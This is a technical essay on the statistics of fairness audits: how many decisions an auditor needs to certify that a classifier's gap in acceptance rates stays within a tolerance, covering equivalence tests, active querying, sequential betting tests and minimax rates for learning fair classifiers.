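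### The cost of a small margin

Both formulas depend on the tolerance only through the margin. The table keeps the lender's acceptance rates at 0.35 and 0.30 and changes only the limit in the contract.

| Tolerance | Margin | Decisions per group, normal approximation | Decisions per group, distribution-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 271 | 900 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1,082 | 3,599 |
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 6,763 | 22,492 |
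| 0.06 | 0.01 | 27,049 | 89,968 |

Halving the margin quadruples the sample needed, and the next section shows that choosing a different cutoff does not change this. A larger tolerance does not help if the classifier's disparity is larger by the same amount. A classifier with acceptance rates of 0.40 and 0.25 under a tolerance of 0.20 also has a margin of 0.05, and it needs 1,058 decisions per group, almost the same as the lender. The classifiers that Zeng and colleagues trained had an average margin of 0.004. Certifying a classifier with that margin at the lender's acceptance rates would take about 169,000 decisions per group.

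No sample is large enough when the margin is zero. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that Verifair may run forever if the limit "just barely holds".

The tolerance does set a minimum sample size, because a margin cannot be larger than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10 and the distribution-free cutoff, an auditor with fewer than 300 decisions per group cannot certify any classifier, even one with an observed gap of zero, because the allowance for sampling error alone exceeds 0.10. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds that tests for discrimination have a similar minimum group size, below which no disparity the auditor could observe would be statistically significant.

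The auditor therefore has to plan around the margin without knowing it, since knowing it would make the audit unnecessary. Huang and Hooker suggest using a pilot sample, or past data from a comparable system, to estimate the variance. A pilot estimates the variance well, because V hardly changes when the acceptance rates are off by a few points, but it estimates the margin very badly. Suppose the lender's auditor runs a pilot with 200 decisions per group. The standard error of the observed gap is 0.047, nearly as large as the margin. If the observed gap is one standard error too low, the auditor will think that fewer than 300 decisions per group are enough, and if it is one standard error too high, the auditor will plan for more than 250,000.

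Small pilots also exaggerate small gaps, because sampling errors that cancel on average in the signed gap no longer cancel once the auditor takes the absolute value. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) calculates the effect for two groups with identical error rates of 0.5 and samples of 500 and 2,000. The true gap is zero, but the observed absolute gap averages about 0.02. The arithmetic is the same for acceptance rates. With a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor who took 0.02 as the true gap would plan for a margin of 0.03 instead of 0.05 and collect nearly three times as many decisions as necessary.

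A better approach is for the lender and the investor to agree on a design margin, the smallest margin at which the lender should have a good chance of passing. The lender can first check its own records to judge whether its classifier is likely to meet that margin. If the true margin turns out to be smaller, the audit will probably be inconclusive and the money spent on it wasted, but the false-certification rate will be the same.

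The lender's auditor can also use the formula to find the margin a classifier needs when only one year's applications are available. With 100 decisions per group, that margin is 0.164 for an 80 percent chance of passing. The lender's gap is 0.05, so one year of records would suffice only if the contract tolerated a gap of about 0.21.

### Dividing the sample between two groups

The calculations so far assume equal numbers from each group, which makes 2,164 decisions in total for the lender under the normal approximation. Suppose instead that the auditor draws at random from all applicants, and that group 0 makes up only 10 percent of them. With N decisions in total, the auditor gets about 0.9N from group 1 and 0.1N from group 0, so that

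N = 6.18 × (0.2275 / 0.9 + 0.21 / 0.1) / 0.05² ≈ 5,819.

Only about 582 of these decisions come from group 0, but they account for 89 percent of the variance. More decisions from group 1 would hardly help, because even if the auditor knew group 1's acceptance rate exactly, they would still need 520 decisions from group 0.

The distribution-free total rises from 7,198 to 19,993. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* also gives a simpler bound that depends only on the size of the smaller group. This bound is convenient in a proof, but an auditor who used it to plan this audit would collect nearly 36,000 decisions instead of 19,993.

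Stratified sampling avoids this waste. The auditor divides the applicants by group and draws a separate random sample from each, as Singh and colleagues recommend. This requires knowing each applicant's group before sampling. If the auditor has to ask applicants for their group, finding 1,082 members of group 0 means asking about 10,800 people. A plain random sample then needs fewer applicants, 5,819, because the auditor also uses every member of group 1 in the sample.

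An auditor of acceptance rates can usually sample equal numbers from each group, though this is not quite the best division. Singh and colleagues find the smallest total sample using Neyman allocation, which divides the sample in proportion to each group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). For the lender, it assigns 51 percent of the sample to group 1 and saves about one decision out of 2,164. Even with acceptance rates of 0.15 and 0.10, it would save less than 1 percent. The savings are small because a classifier close to compliance has similar acceptance rates in both groups, and so similar standard deviations. Neyman allocation can save more when both rates are close to zero, or for measures whose variance differs more between groups.

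The auditor can save more if the question concerns only past decisions. When the auditor samples without replacement from a file of N decisions per group, the variance of each observed rate shrinks by a factor of about 1 − n/N, which is called the finite-population correction. If n is the sample size without the correction, the auditor now needs only

n × N / (n + N).

If the lender has 2,000 past decisions in each group, the finite population correction reduces the required sample from 1,082 to 703 per group. With 100 in each group, the required sample is 92, so sampling saves little over providing the whole file. Singh and colleagues omit the correction because they assume a population much larger than the sample. An auditor certifying how a classifier treats future applicants must also omit it, even if the file contains every past decision.

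### Sample sizes for the impact ratio

An auditor who has to certify an impact ratio instead of a gap can use the same method on a logarithmic scale. Let R = p₀/p₁ be the ratio of group 0's selection rate to group 1's. The variance of the logarithm of the observed ratio is approximately W/n, where

W = (1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₀)/p₀.

The margin is now the distance between ln R and ln 0.8, so

n = (z for 1 − α + z for power)² × W / (ln R − ln 0.8)².

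If the true rates are equal, ln R is zero and the distance is 0.223. With a selection rate of 50 percent in both groups, W is 2 and the auditor needs about 249 decisions per group. With a selection rate of 5 percent, W is 38 and the auditor needs about 4,719. The precision of the ratio depends mainly on the number of people selected, and 4,719 decisions at the lower rate include only about 236 selections, compared with about 125 among 249 decisions at the higher rate.

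These figures assume that the limit protects only group 0. Under the four-fifths rule, either group's rate could be less than 0.8 times the other's, so Huang and Hooker test whether the log ratio lies between −0.223 and +0.223. When the true rates are equal, the log ratio is equally close to both limits, and the figures rise to 344 and 6,536.

A low selection rate makes it harder to certify a limit on the ratio between two groups' selection rates, but easier to certify a limit on the gap between them. The table compares the two for a classifier that treats both groups equally and an audit that checks for violations in either direction.

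| Selection rate in both groups | Decisions per group to certify a gap of at most 0.05 | Decisions per group to certify a ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1,713 | 344 |
| 5 percent | 326 | 6,536 |

An employer that hires one applicant in twenty may therefore need far fewer decisions to certify a limit on the gap in hiring rates, but at such low rates the same limit allows much greater relative inequality.

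The lender would need 5,443 decisions per group to show that it satisfies the four-fifths rule, about five times as many as for its tolerance of 0.10. The number is larger because the lender's ratio of 0.86 is close to the rule's minimum of 0.8.

The logarithmic method also fails when one group has no selections, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A group with 50 decisions and a selection rate of 5 percent will have no selections about 8 percent of the time. An auditor with so few selections should use an exact method or conclude that the sample is too small.

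### An example from census data

Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicts a high income for 44.0 percent of white people and 34.8 percent of Black people, a gap of 0.09. They set the tolerance to zero and calculated that an auditor would need 855 people in total to detect the gap with 80 percent power, using the cautious 1.96 quantile. That total assumes the best division between the groups. Because Black people make up only 7 percent of the data, a plain random sample would have to contain about 3,400 people.

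The required sample size varied enormously with the measure of fairness. The true positive rate was 0.79 for white people and 0.68 for Black people, and they calculated that detecting this gap would take 1,379 people. Only people who really have high incomes count toward the true positive rate, so much of the sample can't be used to estimate it. The total is 1.6 times the previous one, even though the gap in true positive rates was larger and so easier to detect. With gaps of the same size, the true positive rate would have required more than twice as many people. The groups differed by only 0.003 in negative predictive value, the share of people predicted to have low incomes who do have them, and detecting that difference would take 846,671 people.

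Their formula is for detecting a violation, so it uses the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance, whereas a certifier's formula uses the margin. The two formulas can give very different sample sizes for the same model. With a tolerance of 0.10, the income model would comply on the demographic parity measure by less than 0.01, so an auditor would need more than 50,000 people from each group to certify it. The data that Singh and colleagues used include only 2,562 Black people.

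## Can a cleverer audit manage with fewer samples?

A cleverer audit can manage with fewer decisions, but usually not many fewer. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, no matter how the auditor analyses randomly chosen decisions. Choosing which applicants to ask about can reduce the sample far more, but only if the auditor knows things about the classifier that outsiders rarely know. Checking the evidence as it comes in lets the auditor stop early if the first results happen to be clear, but makes the audit longer if they are not.

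### A lower bound from two classifiers

An audit needs enough data to distinguish a borderline classifier, whose gap equals the tolerance, from a compliant one, whose gap is smaller by the margin m. With the false-certification rate and power used so far, it has to pass the compliant classifier at least 80 percent of the time and the borderline one at most 5 percent of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well data can do this. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the data are under one classifier than under the other. For a single decision, with acceptance rate q under the compliant classifier and p under the borderline one, it is

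kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergences of independent decisions add up, so n decisions per group have n times the divergence of one decision per group. Processing the data can never increase the divergence, and this includes reducing them to a verdict of pass or fail. A verdict that passes one classifier 80 percent of the time and the other 5 percent of the time has a divergence of

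kl(0.80, 0.05) = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.95) ≈ 1.91.

The decisions behind the verdict must have a divergence at least that large.

The bound is strongest when the two classifiers are as alike as possible. With acceptance rates near one half, let the borderline classifier accept ½ + δ/2 of group 1 and ½ − δ/2 of group 0. Let the compliant one accept ½ + (δ − m)/2 and ½ − (δ − m)/2. Each group's rate then differs by only m/2 between the two classifiers. Near one half, two rates that differ by h have a divergence of about 2h², so each group contributes m²/2 and the two together contribute m². This gives

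n × m² ≥ 1.91, approximately.

At a margin of 0.05, any audit of random decisions needs at least about 763 decisions per group. The normal approximation in the previous section gave 1,237 for the same margin and rates.

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance cannot remove that difference by choosing a better cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two known classifiers compares how likely the data are under each. In large samples, this amounts to a cutoff on the observed gap. The equivalence test already uses such a cutoff and needs about 1,237 decisions per group. The bound of 763 is lower because it also covers audits that stop early, where it applies to the average number of decisions.

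For other acceptance rates, the bound is roughly 3.81 × V/m², where V is again p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀). For the lender, it is about 664 decisions per group, compared with 1,082 in the fixed-sample audit. The bound is smaller when acceptance rates are near 0 or 1 because decisions vary less. For a classifier that accepts 6 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other, with the same tolerance, it is about 136.

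### No margin, no certificate

No finite sample gives useful power when the margin is zero. The chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of every possible set of n decisions per group that would earn a pass. Each probability is a polynomial in p₁ and p₀, so the sum cannot jump as the gap crosses the tolerance. If the chance of passing is at most 5 percent for every gap above the tolerance, it is at most 5 percent at the tolerance too. More data make this chance rise more steeply as the gap falls below the tolerance, but it always starts at 5 percent or less.

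A tiny margin is little better than none. At the lender's acceptance rates, a classifier with a margin of 0.004, the average in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, would pass about 7 percent of audits with 1,082 decisions per group and about 15 percent with 10,000. A developer who wants a certificate therefore has to aim for a gap well below the limit.

### Choosing which applicants to ask about

So far the auditor has seen only the groups and decisions of people drawn at random. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study an auditor who can describe any applicant to the company and get the classifier's decision. They assume that the auditor knows how the features are distributed in each group and which family the classifier comes from, such as all linear classifiers. The auditor could then calculate the gap for any classifier in the family without asking the company anything,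 so the only unknown is which one the company uses.

Random sampling lets the auditor estimate the gap to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² queries, regardless of the family.

The best case for choosing queries is a linear classifier with d features that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each group. Such a classifier separates accepted from rejected applicants with a flat boundary. Once the features are standardised, a group's acceptance rate depends only on how far the boundary is from the group's average applicant and on which side. To find this distance, the auditor changes one feature at a time and repeatedly halves the interval in which the decision flips. This takes on the order of d queries, up to logarithmic factors. If the auditor instead uses random sampling whenever it needs fewer queries, the total is of order min(d, 1/ε²), and Yan and Zhang prove that no method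 can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

Their formula gives the number of queries needed. To estimate the gap to within 0.05, the auditor can estimate each group's acceptance rate to within 0.025. That takes roughly 230 queries per group with 10 features, but about 3,100 with 100 features, far more than the random sample of 1,082. The procedure also requires queries about applicants who couldn't exist. With 10 features, it starts each search more than 10,000 standard deviations from the average applicant, and a real lender's system would probably reject such an application as an error.

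For richer families the advantage disappears. Yan and Zhang measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of applicants to whom members of the family can assign every possible combination of decisions. When this number is much larger than 1/ε², they prove that some classifier and population require on the order of 1/ε² queries, however the auditor chooses them. Their proof draws each applicant's decision independently at random, with a slight bias towards yes or no, and the auditor has to work out which way the bias goes. Asking about one applicant then reveals nothing about the others, so a chosen applicant is no more informative than a random one. The proof then compares two cases, as above. The constants are very loose (at ε = 0.025 the lower bound is less than one query), so the result describes how the number of queries grows as ε shrinks but can't be used to plan a sample.

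Choosing queries by a deterministic rule can even be worse than sampling at random. In another of the paper's examples, group 1 consists of n equally common types of applicant, and the classifier may accept any combination of types and reject the rest. A deterministic rule needs more than n/2 queries to guarantee an error below one quarter, because the unqueried types could all be accepted or all be rejected. With 10,000 types, that is more than 5,000 queries, whereas about 24 random queries achieve the same accuracy nine times out of ten.

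### When the auditor doesn't know the model

An auditor of a deployed proprietary model rarely has the knowledge that Yan and Zhang assume. A lender may treat even the type of model as a trade secret. If the model is a large neural network or a combination of many decision trees, it belongs to a very broad family of models. To learn how features are distributed in each group, the auditor also needs a large set of applicant records that include group membership. If the auditor assumes the wrong family, the estimate can be wrong by any amount, and the stated error rate no longer holds.

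The same problem affects an auditor who reconstructs the classifier and calculates the copy's gap. If the copy's decisions differ from the classifier's for a share e of applicants, the error in the gap can be as large as e divided by the smaller group's share of the population. When that group makes up 10 percent of the population, the copy must match the classifier for at least 99.5 percent of applicants to guarantee the gap to within 0.05.

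Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, do not assume that the classifier comes from a known family. They write a classifier with yes-or-no features as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain features are present. The auditor sorts these functions into batches, estimates the total weight of each batch from queries, discards the light batches and divides the heavy ones further. It then estimates the gap from the few functions that remain. This method improves on random sampling for measuring how often small changes to an applicant flip the decision, with the number of queries growing as 1/ε. For the gap, the number still grows as 1/ε², as in random sampling, and their lower bound grows at the same rate.

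In their experiments, the Fourier method had a smaller average error than random sampling for all nine combinations of three datasets and three types of model. For logistic regression on COMPAS, its error was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for random sampling, but for a random forest on drug-consumption data the errors were 0.120 and 0.127. Yan and Zhang's method could run on only one of the nine combinations because it needs a finite list of candidate classifiers.

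These results are weak evidence that the method saves queries. For neural networks on COMPAS, random sampling had an average error of 0.225, about the error expected from six random decisions per group. Either this baseline used very few decisions, or it did much worse than random sampling should. Several of the COMPAS errors also match those for a student performance dataset to three decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake.

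*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) again assumes a known family, but of comparisons instead of classifiers. The auditor submits one applicant from each group and learns only the differences between the decisions they receive. With two groups, the answer is +1, 0 or −1. A bias probe is a function that predicts these answers. The auditor begins with a set of candidate probes, asks only about combinations of applicants on which the remaining candidates disagree, and eliminates every candidate that gets an answer wrong.

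In their bounds, ε is the share of combinations on which the final probe is wrong. With two groups, the error in the gap is then at most 2ε. As ε shrinks, the number of queries grows no faster than 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and it can stop growing if the family is simple enough. They measure simplicity with the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two possible answers, and the multi-star number, which counts how many combinations the family can single out one at a time.

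The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε comes from assuming that one of the candidates is exactly right. With about 100 random queries, an auditor can then rule out a candidate that is wrong on 1 percent of combinations, whereas an auditor without candidates has to average out the variation between applicants.

Ajarra and Basu ran experiments on COMPAS, German credit data and the student data. After 1,000 queries, their method generally had a much smaller error than random sampling or reconstruction, though reconstruction was essentially exact when it found the right model in its list. In a comparison limited to linear models and two groups, their error on COMPAS was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. A random sample of 1,000 decisions per group typically has an error of about 0.02. The two methods can achieve such small errors when the model is linear and the auditor knows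 it.

They also tested a company that falsifies some of its answers to hide a disparity. They defend against this by asking about many similar combinations and taking the most common answer. With up to 40 percent of answers open to falsification, their average error on a linear COMPAS model rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of reconstruction rose from zero to 0.074. The defence works only if similar applicants usually get similar decisions and the company falsifies each answer with a probability below one half.

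Showing an auditor only the differences between decisions may also reassure a company that worries about someone copying its model. A random-sample audit could use the same kind of query without losing accuracy, because the average difference over random pairs equals the observed gap.

### Betting against fairness

An auditor who knows nothing about the model can still sample fewer decisions by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary tests become unreliable when used this way, because each repeated test is another chance to reject by luck. If an auditor tests for a zero gap at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first rejection, a classifier with no gap will fail about 19 percent of the time.

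Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the classifier is unfair. The audit goes as follows:

1. Before seeing the next pair of decisions, one from each group, the gambler chooses a bet λ. A positive bet predicts that the classifier favours group 1, and a negative bet predicts that it favours group 0.
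2. The auditor reveals the decisions Y₁ and Y₀, where 1 means accepted and 0 means rejected.
3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀). With λ = 0.2, it grows by a fifth if only the member of group 1 is accepted, shrinks by a fifth if only the member of group 0 is accepted, and otherwise stays the same.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05, the auditor stops and rejects the hypothesis of a zero gap. Otherwise the gambler bets again.

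If the gap is zero, each multiplier averages 1, whatever the bet, so the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to quit at 20 would have an expected wealth above 1, which a fair game does not allow. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole game, so the auditor can check the gambler's wealth after every pair, stop at any time and continue later, and the error rate will still be at most 5 percent.

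If there is a gap, the gambler can make money by betting in the right direction. Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after each pair based on the results so far, keeping it between −½ and ½. For a gap of size D, they prove that the average number of pairs before stopping is at most of order (1/D²) × ln(1/(αD²)). In the worst case, this is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

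They also describe what to do if the data run out. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects if the wealth is at least U/α. With a wealth of 10, the auditor rejects with probability one half. The rule is valid if the auditor uses it only once, but few clients would be happy with a verdict that depended on a random number.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. They tested for differences in true positive rates using data on credit defaults, insurance and the census. The true differences were about 0.03 for credit and 0.06 for insurance. They give 1.1 for the census, which is impossible for a difference between two rates. Without a correction, the repeated permutation tests produced false findings far too often, in some cases more than half the time. With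 a correction that halved the significance level for each new batch, they were valid in the ordinary setting but slow. Betting stayed within its stated error rate and was almost always the fastest method at a given rate of false findings.

### Betting on compliance

A wealth of 20 in this game is evidence that a gap exists, not that it is too large. Chugg and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance δ, in which the gambler splits the initial wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap. The multipliers are 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀ − δ) and 1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁ − δ), and the auditor declares a violation if either game multiplies its stake by 2/α, or 40. The range they give for λ includes negative values, which the auditor must exclude because a negative bet would make money on average when the gap is well within the tolerance, leading to false accusations.

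To certify compliance, the auditor reverses the bets, using the multipliers

1 + λ(δ − (Y₁ − Y₀)) and 1 + λ(δ + (Y₁ − Y₀)),

again with λ never negative. If the gap is δ or more, the first multiplier averages at most 1. If it is −δ or less, the second does. The auditor issues a certificate once both games have reached a wealth of 20, though not necessarily at the same time. Each game can start with a full wealth of 1, because a classifier can break the limit in only one direction, as in the equivalence test.

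For the lender, a bet of 0.11 is close to the best choice in the first game:

| Decisions in the pair | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Only group 1's applicant accepted | 0.901 |
| Both accepted or both rejected | 1.011 |
| Only group 0's applicant accepted | 1.121 |

If the auditor can keep sampling without limit, the lender will eventually get its certificate, after about 1,060 pairs on average. Some audits take far longer, so a contract would need a maximum. An 80 percent chance of passing requires a maximum of about 1,520 pairs, and the average audit then uses about 890. The fixed-sample audit always uses 1,082, so the betting audit needs about 18 percent fewer pairs on average but may need 40 percent more. At 100 applications per group a year, even the average betting audit would take almost nine years.

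Betting saves more when the margin is larger than planned. Suppose the contract limits the gap in only one direction and the classifier accepts 35 percent of both groups. With the same bet of 0.11, the auditor could stop after about 370 pairs on average, whereas a fixed sample planned for a margin of 0.05 would still require 1,082. This helps with the planning problem in the previous section, where a pilot sample could not show how large the margin was. But a fixed bet still depends on a guess about the margin. At a bet of 0.11, the wealth tends to shrink if the true margin is below about 0.024, even though the classifier complies. Adjusting the bet as results come in avoids this, but finding a good bet takes extra decisions.

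An audit of a classifier right at the limit will usually use the maximum number of samples. The auditor can save time by abandoning the audit when the wealth falls very low, which reduces the power but cannot increase the false-certification rate. Abraham Wald, who pioneered sequential testing in the 1940s, designed a test with both an upper and a lower stopping point. If the auditor knew the exact acceptance rates of the two classifiers they were trying to tell apart, Wald's test would use about 664 decisions per group on average for the lender, which is the lower bound. A real auditor doesn't know those rates and has to guard against every possible violator, so they can get close to 664 but shouldn't expect to reach it.

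### Several streams at once

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) extends betting to k streams of data, such as one for each demographic group. The null hypothesis is that every stream has an average of zero, and the test raises an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence that at least one does not. A separate gambler bets on each stream, and the auditor combines their wealths. The usual method is to look only at the richest gambler and increase the threshold from 1/α to k/α. The alternatives are to average the wealths, to multiply them, or to take half the average plus half the product, which Bharti and colleagues call the balanced test.

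The table gives the main terms in their upper bounds on the average time to an alarm, for many streams and a small α.

| Method | One stream is off | All streams are off |
|---|---|---|
| Richest gambler | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

Multiplying turns weak evidence from many streams into strong evidence, but when only one stream is off, the bets on the other streams shrink the product. In a simulation with 250 streams, when 1 percent were off, the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was about as fast as the best method. When 75 percent were off, the product and the balanced test usually finished within about 50 steps, well before the other two methods.

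They found the same pattern with a medical image classifier whose predictions were off by at least 0.05 for eight of ten groups of images. The product and the balanced test were fastest. After they corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, the richest gambler and the average were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

Multiplying the wealths is safe only when the streams are independent. If an auditor compares several groups with the same reference group, an unusual run of decisions in the reference group affects every stream, and the chance of a false alarm can exceed α.

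An auditor who wants to certify that several groups comply, rather than raise an alarm when one doesn't, cannot pool the evidence in any of these ways. Bets on nine compliant groups could produce enough wealth to hide a tenth group that violates the limit, so the wealth from each group's bets has to reach 20 separately.

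## What does it cost to learn a classifier that respects the limit?

Keeping the gap within a limit makes a classifier less accurate. Some accuracy would be lost even with unlimited data, because the most accurate classifier may exceed the limit. Limited data reduce accuracy further, because the developer has to estimate both the outcome probabilities and each group's threshold. Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on how fast this further loss can shrink as the training data grow, and give a method that achieves that rate.

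### Why each group gets its own threshold

Suppose a lender serves two groups of equal size and knows every applicant's probability of repaying, η. In group 1, η is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and in group 0 it is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. If refusing a good borrower is as bad as accepting a defaulter, the most accurate rule is to accept everyone whose η is above one half. This rule accepts 62.5 percent of group 1 and 37.5 percent of group 0, so the gap is 0.25. It gets 28.75 percent of decisions wrong, because the lender knows only the probabilities and not who will repay.

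With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender has to refuse some members of group 1 whom it would have accepted, or accept some members of group 0 whom it would have refused. The cheapest decisions to change are those about people with η close to one half. Accepting a person instead of refusing them lowers the expected number of mistakes by

η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1,

which is close to zero for such people.

The effect of a decision on the gap depends on the size of the group. Write w₁ and w₀ for the two groups' shares of the population. (Zeng and colleagues call the shares p₁ and p₀, which here already stand for acceptance rates.) In a population of N people, accepting one more member of group 1 raises the gap by 1/(Nw₁), and accepting one more member of group 0 lowers it by 1/(Nw₀). Now let the lender put a price t on the gap, measured in error rate. Accepting a member of group 1 is worthwhile only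 if the saving in errors exceeds the price of the larger gap:

(2η − 1)/N > t/(Nw₁), which means η > 1/2 + t/(2w₁).

For a member of group 0 the price becomes a reward, so the lender accepts if

η > 1/2 − t/(2w₀).

The lender raises t from zero until the gap falls to the tolerance. Here that happens at t = 0.06, with thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44 and acceptance rates of 55 and 45 percent. The error rate rises to 29.2 percent, an increase of 45 mistakes per 10,000 applicants.

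No classifier within the tolerance makes fewer mistakes. The two thresholds give the lowest possible value of

error rate + t × gap,

because they make the better choice for each person separately. A classifier with a lower error rate must therefore have a larger gap, and the gap is already at the limit.

When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves more. If group 0 made up 10 percent of the applicants, the thresholds would be about 0.51 and 0.39, because changing one decision in group 0 would shift that group's acceptance rate nine times as much as changing one decision in group 1 would shift group 1's. The limit would then cause about 16 extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants instead of 45.

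If many people have exactly the threshold probability, accepting all of them may push the gap too low and refusing all of them may leave it too high. The lender then has to accept some of them at random. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) therefore defines the optimal classifier as a randomised one, and uses the same shifted thresholds for training under privacy constraints. Chen (2022) gently introduces the result in *A short note on the algorithmic fairness*. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to other measures, including equality of opportunity, in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*.

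### When the limit has no effect

Zeng and colleagues distinguish three cases by the gap that the most accurate unrestricted classifier would have. In the example, that gap is 0.25.

If the tolerance is below 0.25, the lender must move its thresholds to meet the limit, and the case is "fairness-impacted". If the tolerance is above 0.25, the case is "automatically fair", so the lender can use one half for both groups and t is zero. A tolerance of exactly 0.25 is the "fair-boundary" case. The best thresholds are still one half, but a developer who sees only a sample cannot tell whether the limit requires an adjustment. In some samples the estimated gap will be slightly above the tolerance, and the developer will move thresholds that were already right.

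Which group's threshold the lender raises also depends on which group the unrestricted classifier favours. If it favoured group 0 by more than the tolerance, t would be negative, and the lender would raise group 0's threshold and lower group 1's.

### A measure that a violator cannot cheat

Statisticians usually judge a learned classifier by its excess risk, which is its error rate minus that of the best classifier. Under a limit on the gap, excess risk can be negative, because a classifier that violates the limit can have a lower error rate than the best one that respects it. In the example, the best classifier within the tolerance has an error rate of 29.2 percent. A developer who ignores the limit gets 28.75 percent, for an excess risk of −0.0045.

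Zeng and colleagues' fairness-aware excess risk corrects this by charging for the difference in the gap:

fairness-aware excess risk = (error rate − best error rate) + t × (gap − best gap).

Both comparisons are with the best classifier within the tolerance, which minimises the error rate plus t times the gap, so the total can never be negative. The developer who ignores the limit has a gap that is 0.15 too large, which adds 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.009. Their error rate is 0.0045 lower, so the total is +0.0045.

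For each person about whom the two classifiers disagree, the measure counts twice the distance between the person's η and their group's best threshold. A wrong decision therefore adds nothing to the measure when the person's η is exactly at the threshold, and adds more the farther η is from it.

A low score does not show that a classifier complies. The developer who ignored the limit scored only 0.0045, even though the classifier's gap was two and a half times the tolerance. The score was low because the penalty is measured in units of error, and in this example a large reduction in the gap adds few errors.

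Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, object that the measure is too lenient on classifiers that comply, because it subtracts from their excess error when the gap is below the tolerance. Suppose a cautious lender uses thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40, which give both groups an acceptance rate of 50 percent. It makes 80 more mistakes per 10,000 than the best classifier within the tolerance, but the measure subtracts 60 for the smaller gap, leaving 20. A contract that sets a tolerance of 0.10 allows no such deduction. Hou and Zhang compare only classifiers that satisfy the limit, so they can use the ordinary difference in error rates.

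### What the theory assumes about the population

How fast a developer can learn depends on how hard the population is to learn about. Zeng and colleagues describe this with three conditions.

Under the smoothness condition, people with similar features have similar probabilities of a good outcome. The number β measures how smooth this relationship is, with larger values meaning smoother. When β = 1, the probability changes at most in proportion to the difference in features. The developer can therefore learn about one applicant from others who resemble them.

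Under the margin condition, the share of a group whose η is within ε of its threshold is at most of order ε^γ. (This condition is different from the margin m, which is the distance between the gap and the tolerance.) In the example, 2.5 percent of each group is within 0.01 of the threshold and 5 percent is within 0.02, so γ is 1. With γ = 5, halving the distance would reduce the share by a factor of 32. A large γ makes classification easier because few people are near the threshold, where they are hard to classify.

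A lower version of the margin condition ensures that the share near the threshold is not too small either. Without it, a developer could move the threshold far while barely changing the acceptance rate, so the data would provide little information about where the threshold should be.

The paper prints the exponent in this lower condition as 1/γ, which must be a misprint for γ. With γ = 5 and ε = 0.01, the printed condition would require a share of order 0.40 near the threshold, while the upper condition would allow only a share of order one in ten billion. The proof in the appendix uses γ, and γ also leads to the stated rate. As of June 2025, Zeng and colleagues had not posted a corrected version to replace the original of March 2024.

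The density condition requires the features to be spread reasonably evenly over the region where people exist, with no part nearly empty and no extreme concentration of people anywhere. Without it, the developer might have to classify people of a kind that hardly ever appears in the training data.

### The minimax lower bound

For populations that satisfy these conditions, Zeng and colleagues prove that every method has a worst-case fairness-aware excess risk of at least a constant times

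n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)),

where n is the number of training records and d is the number of features. This is a minimax bound: the developer may choose the best possible method, but has to use it on whichever population suits it least.

The term with β and d comes from estimating outcome probabilities. It is the known rate for classification without a fairness limit, and it is slower with more features because the same number of records then includes fewer people who resemble any one applicant. The term with only γ comes from estimating the thresholds. It does not depend on the number of features, since a threshold is a single number for each group.

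The slower term determines the rate in large samples. The threshold term is slower when

γ > 1 + d/(2β).

The table gives the exponents for six features and β = 1, where the crossover is at γ = 4. A smaller exponent means a slower rate.

| γ | Exponent for outcome probabilities | Exponent for thresholds | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Probabilities |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | Probabilities |
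| 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | Equal |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Thresholds |

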